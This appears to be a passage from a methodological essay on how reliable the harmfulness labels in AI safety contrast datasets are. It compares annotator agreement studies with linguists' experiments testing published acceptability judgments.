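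Even when annotators agree on a comparison, the reply they judge less harmful may still be harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. For its "harmless" portion, crowdworkers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, without any definition of harm. The other reply was recorded as preferred. The auditors labelled preferred replies by hand and found that 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to produce a useful answer. A contrast dataset that used the preferred replies as its harmless set would mislabel nearly half of them.

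### What 82% agreement implies about errors

Suppose every question-answer pair in BeaverTails has a true label, and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Setting this to 0.8168 gives an e of about 0.10. The equation has a second solution, 0.90, in which both annotators are nearly always wrong. Agreement alone can't rule that out, but it is implausible. A majority vote among three annotators with an e of 0.10 would be wrong only about 3% of the time, which most researchers would accept. The same calculation for the harmfulness rankings gives an error rate of about 0.27.

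Agreement would also be 81.7% if nobody ever made a mistake, but 37% of the pairs divided people evenly and everyone agreed on the rest. Two annotators would then agree on all of the undisputed pairs and half of the disputed ones. A majority vote would have no errors to remove, and its result on a disputed pair would depend only on which three people happened to be asked.

| | True labels, 10% error rate | No errors, 37% of pairs evenly disputed |
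|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Three annotators are unanimous | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Majority label changes when three new people vote | 6% | 18% |
| Ten annotators split 6–4 or 5–5 | 1% | 24% |

The first two rows are identical because three people choosing between two labels are either unanimous or split two to one, so the agreement rate between pairs of people determines how often all three agree. BeaverTails has little more than three labels per question-answer pair, so it can hardly distinguish the situations in these two rows, whereas ten labels per question-answer pair would separate them easily.

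Shared errors are harder to detect. Suppose annotators each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, but the instructions also mislead all of them about one pair in ten. Agreement stays at 81.7%, because annotators misled in the same way still agree. A majority vote of three annotators is now wrong about 12% of the time instead of 3%, and hiring more annotators barely helps. For this reason, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn against treating agreement as evidence of validity in *Data Annotation as Measurement*.

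### A hundred raters per conversation

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected enough ratings of 1,340 conversations to see how opinion divides on each one. In these conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Between 60 and 70 people in the United States and India rated each of 990 conversations. For the other 350, the researchers recruited 123 Americans, balanced by age and ethnicity, who each rated all 350. Raters answered 16 or 24 safety questions about each conversation, and each answer counts as one of the dataset's more than 2.5 million ratings. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the researchers counted that rater as calling the conversation unsafe.

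*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. If each rater had a 10% chance of error, about ten would be in the minority, and 35 would be practically impossible. But such a large minority doesn't prove that the question has no right answer, since a third of people might also get a difficult maths problem wrong.

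The split partly followed race. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. These groups are small, and Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration. Chance alone could produce a gap this large in a few of the 350 conversations.

Their statistical models are better evidence, because they use about 100,000 rater-conversation pairs and account for differences in how strict raters are and how harmful conversations are. The models showed strong combined effects of race and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Raters of every ethnic group responded to how harmful a conversation was, but Indigenous and South Asian raters responded more strongly. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the evidence for that group is weak.

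Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority vote on each of the 350 conversations with a label from a trust-and-safety expert, which five other experts had checked. The two differed on 34% of conversations. In most of these cases the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The reverse happened in only 4% of all 350 conversations. Independent mistakes mostly cancel out among a hundred voters, so they can't explain much of this gap. Either the experts and the crowd applied different standards, or many people on one side made the same mistake.

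### Raters with experience of the harm

Crowdworkers might disagree because they know little about the harms in question. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied harms to disabled people with four raters who had personal experience of disability and expertise in areas such as accessibility. All three authors did some of the labelling, so unfamiliarity with the definitions is unlikely to explain disagreement.

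The raters first scored 175 prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The prompts included adversarial requests, such as asking why people with visual impairments should not vote, and everyday questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. Agreement on harmfulness was fairly good, with an alpha of 0.632 (a measure related to kappa that can handle several raters and a graded scale). The raters differed in severity, with median scores ranging from 2 to 4, but they ranked the 12 categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

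This correlation overstates how far the raters agree about individual prompts, because each category contains at least ten prompts and averaging over them cancels much of the disagreement. It is also hard to reconcile with the study's finding that each rater's highest-scoring categories matched their own disability, since four people with nearly identical rankings can't differ much in which categories they score highest.

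The raters then judged three chatbots' replies to all of the prompts. Two raters labelled each of the 525 replies "harmful" or "safe", and the mean kappa was only 0.31. They agreed on 73% of the replies, not far below the figure for BeaverTails, but because most were labelled safe, they would have agreed on about 61% by chance. Kappa was lowest for replies that might express pity (0.09) and for those that might ignore a disability where it mattered (0.18). It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping.

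A fifth rater settled the 143 disputes, labelling 57 of the replies harmful and 86 safe. That brought the number of replies labelled harmful to 124, so one person's casting vote decided 46% of the "harmful" labels. This rater had tested AI systems but had no experience of disability, and Kim and colleagues report that the rater flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the category.

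### Harmful to whom?

The label "harmful" also doesn't specify who is harmed. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, made this explicit by asking 637 people to rate how harmful they found AI-generated images themselves and how harmful others would find them. The participants varied in gender and came from three age groups and five ethnic groups. Each rated about 50 of the study's 1,000 images.

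Every group rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. The ethnic groups' averages differed by up to 0.39 points for harm to themselves but by only 0.20 for harm to others. Some of the apparent disagreement between groups could therefore depend on which question people think they are answering. The published agreement scores fit this, since they are higher for harm to others (0.658) than for harm to oneself (0.568), although the paper's text describes them the other way round.

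The difference between the two ratings was also smaller for women than for men. This doesn't seem to be because raters saw their own group in the images. Sexual and gender-related images might have disproportionately shown women, making the harm feel more personal to female raters, but the result hardly changed when Wang, Díaz and colleagues removed 350 such images. The same was true for non-White raters when the researchers removed 200 images related to race or nationality.

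### Language models as annotators

Many researchers now use language models to label harmful text, and the models' labels conflict too. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five models label the BeaverTails answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels to between 10 and 20% of the answers, even when both models came from the same family.

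They estimate that relabelling the smaller version of BeaverTails, which has about 30,000 pairs and only one human label for each, could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. The estimate extrapolates from models to people and from one category to all 14. However, if two people disagreed as often as they did in the larger version, on 18.3% of pairs, a second person would change a similar number of labels, about 5,500.

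The five models were GPT-4o, a smaller version of it and three small Qwen models, all old by 2026 standards. Newer models may do better, at least when given a detailed definition of harm. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three frontier models were unanimous more often than three humans on conversations from HarmBench. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the same level of agreement between people who work independently.

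Disagreement between specialised safety classifiers also depends on the topic. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), pairs of these classifiers had kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer replies about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others did, but more about chemical weapons and explosives. A researcher who used ShieldGemma to choose harmful texts would get a different mix of topics than with another classifier, and possibly a different harmfulness direction.

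### Why annotators disagree

An agreement score doesn't show whether annotators were careless, misunderstood the task, lacked information, or sincerely disagreed. Each cause needs a different response. Retraining, for example, helps with carelessness but can't supply information missing from the text. Harvey and colleagues cite research showing that managers often blame annotators for low agreement and refuse to pay them, even when the instructions or the data are at fault.

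Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to look for. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 American raters, mainly for working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Plenty of disagreement remained, so this kind of carelessness explained only part of it at most. They say they couldn't fully separate the remaining noise from sincere differences. Homan and colleagues also treat unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a warning sign, though they checked each flagged rater by hand. Filtering out raters for frequent disagreement can remove sincere dissenters along with careless raters, and it makes people look more unanimous than they are.

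Asking people to rate the same items twice would be a better test of whether disagreement is noise or reflects settled views. If it were pure noise, people would contradict their own earlier ratings as often as they contradict one another. If it came from settled views, they would repeat their own ratings and still disagree with other people's. However, people may repeat a rating because they remember it, which would complicate the comparison.

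Researchers rarely check whether the same person gives the same label twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, only 56 of which reported repeat ratings by the same person. The closest figures for harm come from *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), in which five members of the research team labelled toxic posts. They gave similar posts the same label about 86 to 91% of the time. These figures only roughly indicate how much noise to expect, because five people are too few for firm conclusions and the posts were similar rather than identical.

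Indirect evidence suggests that people's differences are stable. In the PluriHarms study, Li and colleagues had 100 Americans rate the same 150 prompts. GPT-4.1 then predicted each person's ratings for prompts it had not been shown. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.254 when given ratings averaged over everyone, but 0.196 when given the person's own ratings. If people's ratings differed from the average only by random noise, their own ratings could not have improved the predictions. But some of the improvement may only reflect certain people's habit of giving high scores to everything, rather than their views about particular harms.

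Demographic and psychological traits explained much less, about 2% of the variation in ratings on their own, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Features of the prompts accounted for 27%. People who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ratings, while educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Race had no significant effect on its own. People seem to have fairly consistent personal standards, but their age, politics and education predict those standards poorly. Recruiting a demographically balanced panel is sensible, but it won't capture most of the differences between individuals.

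Raters can disagree because they misunderstand the instructions or because the instructions are unclear. Oesterling and colleagues inferred the rule that each DICES rater seemed to follow and compared it with the rule the experts seemed to follow. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had replied safely. They had misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the reply. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't clearly cover these cases, so it would be unfair to call those raters wrong.

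The same kind of misunderstanding appears in the image study, where raters kept commenting on the written prompt despite instructions to focus on the image. If people disagree about which text a label applies to, the resulting contrast dataset will mix harmful requests with harmful answers.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same set of requests together with a chatbot's responses, and they agreed on 92.57% of them (a kappa of 0.664). Existing labels for the requests alone matched the two people's labels only 61% and 57% of the time, mostly because the chatbot had responded safely to a malicious request. Both sets of labels could be right, because the existing labels describe only the request, while the two people were judging the whole exchange.

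The disagreement between those two people was also lopsided. One flagged 161 items and the other 103. The published percentages imply that they disagreed on 78 of 1,050 items, so in 68 cases only the first person saw harm, and in ten only the second did. That looks more like one person being stricter than like two different ideas of harm.

Sometimes an item doesn't contain enough information for raters to judge whether it is harmful. One image in the study by Wang, Díaz and colleagues showed a sleeping man covered in red paint. Several raters wrote that, without the caption, people would take the paint for blood. Better instructions can settle such a case only if they tell raters whether to take the caption into account.

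Differences in experience and differences in values are the hardest to separate, but they call for different treatment. Experience can give a rater information that others lack. In one DisaBench prompt, someone who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong. A rater with agoraphobia may know that such a list worsens the anxiety, while another rater sees only a helpful answer. The first rater may be right, in which case outvoting them would make the label worse. Raters with different values, however, can know the same facts and still disagree about whether a pitying tone is harmful. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers should keep such variation as information instead of assuming one true label.

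Kim and colleagues argue that their raters' disagreements about pity did not come from vague guidelines, because the same guidelines produced good agreement on physical harm. This argument is only moderately convincing, since guidelines can be clear about one category and vague about another, and the pity category had only 11 prompts.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues collected 5,372 comments in which raters explained their judgments, and had GPT-4o identify the moral concerns in them. Raters agreed slightly less about images whose comments mentioned care for others or purity (a moral concern related to disgust), while the other four moral concerns had no significant link to agreement. This suggests values play a part in the disagreement, but a third of the raters left no comments, and people's explanations of their own judgments are often unreliable.

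### Agreement on clear cases

Most contrast datasets for harmfulness avoid much of this disagreement by using clear cases, such as a request for bomb instructions and a question about yoga. Li and colleagues found that people disagreed most about prompts of medium to fairly high harmfulness, and they criticise safety datasets for concentrating on the extremes. But that is a reasonable choice for someone who only wants correctly labelled examples.

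Other studies also find better agreement on clearer cases. For *BabelSafe* (2026), people in 13 language settings judged whether texts broke a stated safety rule. Their judgments matched the dataset's labels 88.1% of the time for the original queries, but 72.6% of the time for responses written to be borderline. In *IndicSafe* (2026), the kappa between human annotators and GPT-4o was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 between human annotators for prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Low agreement in studies that select difficult cases is therefore a poor guide to the error rate in AdvBench or Alpaca.

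Even so, annotators in BabelSafe disagreed with the labels for the original queries in about one in eight judgments, although they could see the relevant rule. A language model had produced those labels, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes rather than the annotators'.

A more serious limitation is that people can agree on clear cases while meaning different things by "harmful". Suppose one annotator thinks of harm as breaking the law, another as causing injury, and a third as doing something morally wrong. All three will call a request for bomb instructions harmful and a question about yoga harmless. Their identical labels won't show which of the three meanings a steering vector captures. To find out, a researcher would need texts that the annotators would label differently because their definitions differ, such as a request for help hiding an affair from a spouse.

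## What happened when linguists tested their own judgments

Syntacticians, the linguists who study how words combine into sentences, have a similar problem. Nearly everyone agrees about sentences that are clearly good or bad, but theories of grammar often depend on sentences that are harder to judge. Experiments with ordinary speakers have tested how reliable linguists' own judgments of these sentences are.

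### Acceptability and grammaticality

English speakers accept "The bear snuffled" and reject "The bear snuffleds". A linguist would print the second sentence with a star, as \*The bear snuffleds, and leave the first unmarked. Many authors also use question marks for sentences that sound odd but not terrible.

Acceptability is how good a sentence sounds to a speaker. Grammaticality is whether the rules in the speaker's head allow it. Nobody can observe those rules directly, so linguists ask speakers about acceptability and infer grammaticality from the answers.

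How acceptable people find a sentence can differ from whether it is grammatical. *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs* (Juzek and Häussler, 2020) gives some examples. "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" is grammatical. The dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, and the rat ate the malt. But people reject it because it is too hard to follow. "The chef who the waiter who the busboy offended frequently admired the musicians" is ungrammatical because it is missing the verb for what the waiter did, but people rate it higher than the complete version.

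Harm labels have a similar gap, because researchers infer how harmful a text is from how harmful it seems to annotators. An annotator who has never heard of the Python programming language could sincerely label "How to kill a Python process" as harmful.

### Judging one's own sentences

In *The empirical base of linguistics* (2019, first published in 1996), Schütze complained that linguists typically collected judgments without the usual experimental controls, and that often "the only subject is the theorist himself or herself". Many linguists do consult other people, though. A defender of the traditional approach, in the post *Acceptability Judgements* (2013) on the blog Faculty of Language, described it as often little more than asking a dozen or so colleagues how one sentence sounds compared with another.

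Gibson and Fedorenko (2010), in *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research*, argued that linguists shouldn't rely on informal judgments from themselves and a few colleagues. If a linguist judges only one pair of sentences, the difference might come from the particular words instead of the grammar. The judges are also too few and too involved in the research. A researcher may dismiss an inconvenient answer by deciding that the speaker must have a different dialect. Colleagues who know the hypothesis may let it influence how they judge a confusing sentence, and people who want to please the researcher may pick up on the researcher's subtle reactions. Their longer paper, *The need for quantitative methods in syntax and semantics research* (2010), adds that a judgment can depend on which other sentences the researcher has just been thinking about.

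One of their examples is the well-known claim that "What did who buy where?" sounds better than "What did who buy?" Linguists proposed several theories to explain why. When researchers tested the claim with ordinary speakers, they didn't find the difference.

Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff replied in the same journal issue. They accepted that linguists' judgments are open to bias, but pointed out that Fedorenko and Gibson's own experiment lacked a control. It compared phrases like "what who carried" and "what who carried when", which differ in length as well as in the number of question words. Culicover and Jackendoff tried "what who carried last week" and found it worse than either. If they are right, some questions with two question words are worse than similar ones with three. Their point about experimental design is good, but their evidence for it is how the sentences sounded to two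 linguists, which is the kind of evidence in dispute.

The linguist Colin Phillips gave the main defence of the traditional method, arguing that no wrong judgment had ever become the basis of a widely accepted generalisation. Gibson and Fedorenko answered with three cases in which they thought one had. Phillips also offered an explanation for why bad judgments should be rare, which Linzen and Oseki (2018) divide into three stages in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*. Colleagues object to doubtful sentences at conferences, reviewers object when the author submits the paper, and later researchers ignore whatever still sounds wrong to them.

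Juzek and Häussler call this process "community agreement". If it works, a star in a journal represents the judgment of many people, not only the author. But the process leaves no record, so a reader can't tell whether two people checked a sentence or two hundred.

Culbertson and Gross found no evidence that knowledge of linguistics makes someone's acceptability judgments more reliable, at least for the kinds of sentences they used. They were testing the philosopher Michael Devitt's argument that linguists should be better judges than other people because they have better theories of language.

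### A random sample of published contrasts

A handful of bad examples can't show how common bad judgments are, especially if a critic chose them. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) therefore drew the examples for *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample* at random from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal whose articles rely almost entirely on informal judgments.

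They estimated that the journal published 1,743 ordinary acceptability judgments on English sentences between 2001 and 2010. From these they sampled 150 sentences marked as bad in the journal and matched each with a good counterpart, from the same article where possible. One pair was a duplicate, which left 149 pairs.

The researchers then wrote more versions of each pair with different words, for a total of eight. The extra versions answer Gibson and Fedorenko's complaint about single examples. The two sentences in a pair nearly always used the same words, so that an odd word would affect both equally.

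They recruited 936 people online, 312 for each of three tasks. The first group gave each sentence a number relative to a reference sentence worth 100. The second rated sentences from 1 to 7. The third saw both sentences of a pair and chose the better one. Each person judged a third of the material, so about 104 people judged each pair in each task.

Sprouse and colleagues analysed each task in five ways, which gave 15 estimates of how often the crowd's judgments matched those in the journal. The table shows nine of them.

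| Task in the study by Sprouse and colleagues | Difference in the published direction | Significant in a standard two-tailed test | Significant in a mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating against a reference sentence | 99% | 92% | 85% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 97% | 93% | 87% |
| Choosing the better sentence | 97% | 94% | 95% |

The first column counts a pair as a success if the crowd favored the expected sentence, even slightly. The other two require a difference too large to attribute to chance, and the mixed-effects model also allows for chance differences between the eight versions of a pair. Sprouse and colleagues prefer the 95% in the bottom right corner, with a margin of error of 5.3 to 5.6 percentage points. They argue, and it seems fair, that choosing between two sentences is the task closest to what linguists do and the best at detecting small differences.

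Eight pairs failed on this measure. For two of them, people significantly preferred the "bad" sentence in the choice task and also rated it higher in both rating tasks. In one of these pairs, the author had starred "There is likely a man to appear" and left "There is likely to appear a man" unmarked. For two other pairs, none of the tasks showed a difference. One of these was "To whom did you give what?", which the author had starred, and "What did you give to whom?"

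Sprouse and colleagues suggest that 95% is high because psychologists accept a 5% risk of a false positive when they test for statistical significance. This is a strange comparison, because that 5% is the risk of finding a difference when there isn't one, not a standard for how many published facts may be wrong. But Sprouse and colleagues offer it only as a starting point, and say that syntacticians may decide to be stricter.

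With 104 people choosing between two sentences, a split of 63 to 41 is significant in a simple two-tailed test, so a pair can count as agreement with the author even if about four people in ten disagree. By the same standard, the label "unsafe" would count as confirmed for the chatbot conversation about "the lynching tree", even though a third of its raters called it safe. The 95% is the share of pairs on which the crowd as a whole leans towards the author, not the share of people who agree with the author on any given pair.

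Agreement between the crowd and the author also doesn't show that either is right about grammar, since both might be reacting to something else, such as how hard a sentence is to follow. Sprouse and colleagues say that their study can't show which method is better. If the methods disagree, one of them is wrong, but it could be either one. Linguists may have let their theories influence them, or untrained speakers may have misread an unusual sentence.

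The study also covers only about half of the English data in the journal. It leaves out judgments about what a sentence can mean (23%) and about whether two phrases can refer to the same person (15%), which people might find harder to make.

### Obvious contrasts and doubtful ones

A random sample of published judgments includes many on which ordinary speakers would almost certainly agree with linguists. In the study, the sentences marked as ungrammatical included "I seem eating sushi", which was paired with "I hate eating sushi", and "Each other like Wallace and Greg".

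The critics were worried about subtler judgments, which Gibson and two colleagues called "theoretically meaningful contrasts" in a 2013 reply to an earlier study by Sprouse and Almeida. Linzen and Oseki explain the resulting problem with the 95% figure, which combines the reliability of the doubtful judgments with the share of obvious ones in the sample.

Suppose 80% of the contrasts in a journal are obvious and never fail. An overall failure rate of 5% then means that a quarter of the remaining contrasts fail. If 90% are obvious, half of the rest fail. Nobody has measured the share of obvious contrasts in *Linguistic Inquiry*, so the overall success rate of 95% could mean that the doubtful ones are fairly reliable or close to worthless.

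Linzen and Oseki used the linguist Alec Marantz's division of examples into three classes. The first is word salad, like "Man the book a woman those to given has". The second illustrates facts that no speaker would dispute, for example that "The men are leaving" is good and "The men is leaving" is bad. The third contains the subtle contrasts. Linzen and Oseki focused on this third class and searched published work on their native languages, Hebrew and Japanese, for judgments that sounded wrong to them. They chose 14 doubtful contrasts in each language and added four obvious ones from the second class as a check.

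Volunteers recruited through Facebook rated every sentence from 1 to 7. They saw the two halves of a contrast with other sentences in between.

| Results of Linzen and Oseki | Hebrew | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 76 | 98 |
| Obvious contrasts that held up | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Doubtful contrasts that held up | 7 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Doubtful contrasts with no significant difference | 5 | 4 |
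| Doubtful contrasts that went significantly the wrong way | 2 | 0 |

Half of the doubtful Hebrew contrasts failed, as did nearly a third of the Japanese ones. In one Hebrew example, an author had marked "Dan handed the envelope" as unacceptable because it doesn't mention who received it. Speakers rated it 6.74 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.86 for the version with a recipient, a difference that seems too small to support a rule of grammar.

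Some of the failures might be real differences that were too small to detect, since the experiments could reliably pick up only differences of about 0.55 points or more. Linzen and Oseki answer that a theorist who relies on a difference smaller than half a point must believe that one linguist can detect a difference that a test of nearly a hundred speakers can't. But sample size matters a lot. When they reran the analysis with 20 randomly chosen Hebrew speakers, only four of the 14 contrasts held up.

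Dialects could also explain a failure, if half the speakers agreed with the author and the other half had the opposite preference. In that case, the differences between each speaker's two ratings should cluster around two values. Linzen and Oseki found only one cluster for each contrast, and for many of the doubtful contrasts the most common difference was zero.

Linzen and Oseki chose the 14 Hebrew contrasts because they looked wrong to a native speaker, so the seven failures don't mean that half of published Hebrew judgments are wrong. They estimate that there were dozens of unproblematic contrasts for each one they doubted. If there were 24, the 14 doubtful contrasts would come from a pool of 350, and seven failures would be 2% of the total. A random sample of Hebrew judgments might then score better than the English one. Linzen and Oseki say they have not found a "replicability crisis".

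Linzen and Oseki's doubts did help predict which contrasts would fail. Of the 28 contrasts they doubted, 11 failed, while none of the eight obvious ones did. They therefore reject Gibson and colleagues' demand for an experiment on every judgment. They propose a public database where linguists can comment and vote on published judgments, and formal experiments only for the disputed ones.

### Do smaller communities check less?

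Linzen and Oseki suspect that English judgments are more reliable because more people check them. When a linguist presents a Hebrew example at a general conference, there may be no Hebrew speakers in the audience. A journal may not find a reviewer who knows both the language and the theory, and later readers have to trust the author.

In one of Linzen and Oseki's Hebrew examples, a 2004 article relied on the claim that Hebrew speakers can say the equivalent of "a brown Swiss cow" but not "a Swiss brown cow". Another linguist had already questioned this claim in a footnote in 2001, but a later paper about Welsh cited the contrast without mentioning the disagreement. Linzen and Oseki's participants showed no significant preference for either order.

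The statistical evidence is weaker. Four of the doubtful Japanese contrasts came from journals specialising in East Asian languages, where reviewers are more likely to be native speakers, and all four held up. The four that failed came from books or general journals. This fits the theory, but the sample is tiny.

Linzen and Oseki also made two comparisons with English. In the study by Sprouse and colleagues, 13 of the sentences had a question mark from their authors, possibly a sign of doubt, and only one of these failed. This suggests that English is more reliable. They then took the 20 English contrasts with the smallest measured differences and found that 11 had gone the wrong way or missed significance on the 1-to-7 scale, which is similar to the Hebrew result. But this second comparison is close to circular, because contrasts selected for showing little or no difference in an experiment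 will often fail in that same experiment.

A larger study of Chinese is more encouraging. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bilingual influences and sources of variability in acceptability judgments*, randomly sampled 337 starred or otherwise doubtful sentences from 68 articles and paired each with a good one. Speakers agreed with the published judgments on 92% of the pairs. Agreement was similar among Mandarin speakers from Beijing and bilingual speakers of Cantonese and Mandarin from Guangzhou. The 92% may be slightly too high, because pairs that failed a first rating experiment were retested in two choice experiments. Like the English figure, it also combines obvious and doubtful contrasts. And Mandarin has many linguists, so we can't infer much from this study about languages that have only a few.

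### Sentences judged one at a time

All of the studies so far tested whether one sentence is better than its partner, but Juzek and Häussler asked whether a star means anything without that comparison. They argue that linguists often compare sentences across pairs and across papers, and that many good sentences in *Linguistic Inquiry* have no bad counterpart.

They randomly sampled 50 starred and 50 unmarked sentences from the journal, without matching them. All came from papers that also used in-between marks such as question marks. Authors could use those marks for sentences they thought were merely odd, which should have made the starred and unmarked groups easier to separate. The 111 American English speakers who remained after exclusions rated all 100 sentences from 1 to 7.

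To compare the ratings with the authors' labels, Juzek and Häussler counted 1 to 3 as unacceptable and 5 to 7 as acceptable, and dropped the 4s. Cohen's kappa was only 0.457. Half of the sentences had stars, so this kappa means that individual ratings matched the author's label about 73% of the time.

Averaging the ratings across people improves their agreement with the labels. Twenty of the 100 sentences had an average rating on the wrong side of the midpoint, so the averages matched the labels 80% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.6. Adjusting for people who gave generally high or low ratings reduced the mismatches to 15. Part of the gap between 0.457 and the near-perfect agreement in the earlier study therefore comes from comparing the labels with individual ratings instead of average ratings.

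Some of the mismatches are large:

| Sentence tested by Juzek and Häussler | Author's label | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| I read something yesterday John had recommended. | bad | 6.08 |
| October 1st, he came back. | bad | 5.74 |
| There will arrive a man tomorrow. | good | 3.33 |
| John is much taller than Mary than Bill is. | good | 2.50 |

When Juzek and Häussler ordered the sentences from worst to best, the average ratings rose almost in a straight line. If the sentences had formed two clean classes, the ratings would have jumped from a low cluster to a high one. Averaging people who gave 1s with people who gave 7s doesn't fully explain the steady rise, because individuals also used the middle of the scale a lot.

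Juzek and Häussler say that this doesn't refute the 95%, and two of the Hebrew contrasts show why. Speakers rated "The books disappeared from the library" 6.81 on average, and the starred version, with the verb first, 6.06. They rated a convoluted question about whom the soldiers had detained 4.03, and its starred counterpart 3.13. In both contrasts the starred sentence scored lower, as published, by 0.75 and 0.90, so a study of pairs would count both as successes.

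Across the two pairs, the starred sentence about the books scores two points higher than the unmarked question about the soldiers, so no cut-off can have both unmarked sentences above it and both starred ones below it. The authors were right about which sentence in each pair is better, but their stars don't mean the same thing across pairs.

In a side analysis, Sprouse and colleagues also looked at their sentences one at a time. Even with the cut-off that worked best, 27 or 28 of 285 sentences, nearly 10%, fell on the wrong side. That is slightly worse than the 7 or 8% of pairs that failed in the same rating tasks, and half the 20% that Juzek and Häussler found. The comparison with Juzek and Häussler isn't entirely fair, though, because they used the midpoint of the scale as their cut-off, while Sprouse and colleagues chose theirs after seeing the ratings. Sprouse and colleagues also averaged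 over eight versions of each sentence, so one odd choice of words mattered less.

The two teams disagree about what causes the mismatches. Sprouse and colleagues warn that different authors may draw the line between good and bad in different places. Juzek and Häussler think this plays only a minor role, because feedback from colleagues and reviewers should have made authors' standards consistent. But whether that feedback works is itself in dispute, so this argument does little to settle the disagreement. They add that if authors did use stars so differently, linguists couldn't safely build on each other's judgments. For someone who has only the labels, the cause hardly matters, because pooling them produces errors either way.

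### What carries over to safety labels

None of these experiments involved harm or honesty, so applying their results to safety datasets is an inference. We probably can't learn much about the disputed items in a harmfulness dataset from a high overall rate of agreement. The contrast between a bomb request in AdvBench and a yoga question in Alpaca resembles Marantz's second class, or even his first. If new annotators agree with 95% of the labels in such a dataset, the other 5% could still include most of the requests on which people's ideas of harm differ. Reporting agreement separately for obvious and doubtful items would be more useful.

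Linzen and Oseki's approach suggests a cheap way to find doubtful labels. Someone who didn't build the dataset could read through it and mark every label that seems wrong, and the researchers could then pay for many independent judgments of those items and a few obvious ones. The failure rate among the marked items wouldn't be an estimate for the whole dataset, because the reader chose them for seeming wrong. Linzen and Oseki's results don't show that half of Hebrew syntax is wrong for the same reason. The reader would also miss any error they shared with the people who wrote the labels, so several readers with different backgrounds would catch more.

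Gibson and Fedorenko's worry about bias also applies to safety contrast datasets. A researcher who writes and labels the prompts, hoping to find a clean direction for harm, is in much the same position as a syntactician judging sentences that bear on their own theory. If a borderline request makes the two classes harder to separate, it's tempting to call it a bad example and drop it.

How researchers can use labels depends on whether the labels order a pair or classify a single text. Suppose one pair of requests has harm scores of 80 and 60 out of 100, and another has scores of 30 and 10. An annotator who compares the requests within each pair correctly labels the 80 and the 30 as harmful and the 60 and the 10 as harmless. The harmful group then averages 55 and the harmless group 35. If a model's activations rise in step with harm, this difference of 20 points in the right direction, so the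 labels could still produce a useful steering vector.

A probe used as a safety filter has a harder task because it must classify each request on its own. No threshold on the harm score can flag the request at 30 and pass the one at 60. A probe that fit all four labels would have to use something other than harm.

This problem occurs in practice. Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of the preferred replies in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset were harmful, but the annotators may well have ordered the pairs correctly. "Less harmful than its partner" would be an accurate label for those replies, though less convenient for training a filter.

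Small communities of experts are also a concern for safety data, though the evidence from linguistics is suggestive at best. Few AI safety researchers can read Khmer or Amharic, so hardly anyone will notice if a translated prompt has lost its harmful meaning or gained one. Labels in specialised subjects are similarly hard to check. Most readers can tell that a request for bomb instructions is harmful, but far fewer can tell whether a question about laboratory technique is dangerous or standard coursework.

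Phillips's defence of informal judgments also depends on people rejudging the sentences they reuse. A syntactician who borrows an English example marked as unacceptable will usually read it and notice if it sounds fine, but a researcher who samples 128 prompts from AdvBench with a line of code doesn't have to read any of them. Dozens of papers can use the same file without anyone rechecking its labels, much as the paper on Welsh repeated the claim about Swiss cows.

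## Turning a graded judgment into a two-way label

A contrast dataset puts every text in one of two sets, but people often judge harm by degrees. Suppose 100 people rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it is to ask which household cleaners give off toxic fumes when mixed, and the average is 50. This could happen in at least three ways. Everyone might find the request moderately harmful. Everyone might think the request is either harmful or harmless, but be unsure which, because they don't know why the person is asking. Or half might be certain it's harmful and answer 100, while the rest are certain it isn't and answer 0.

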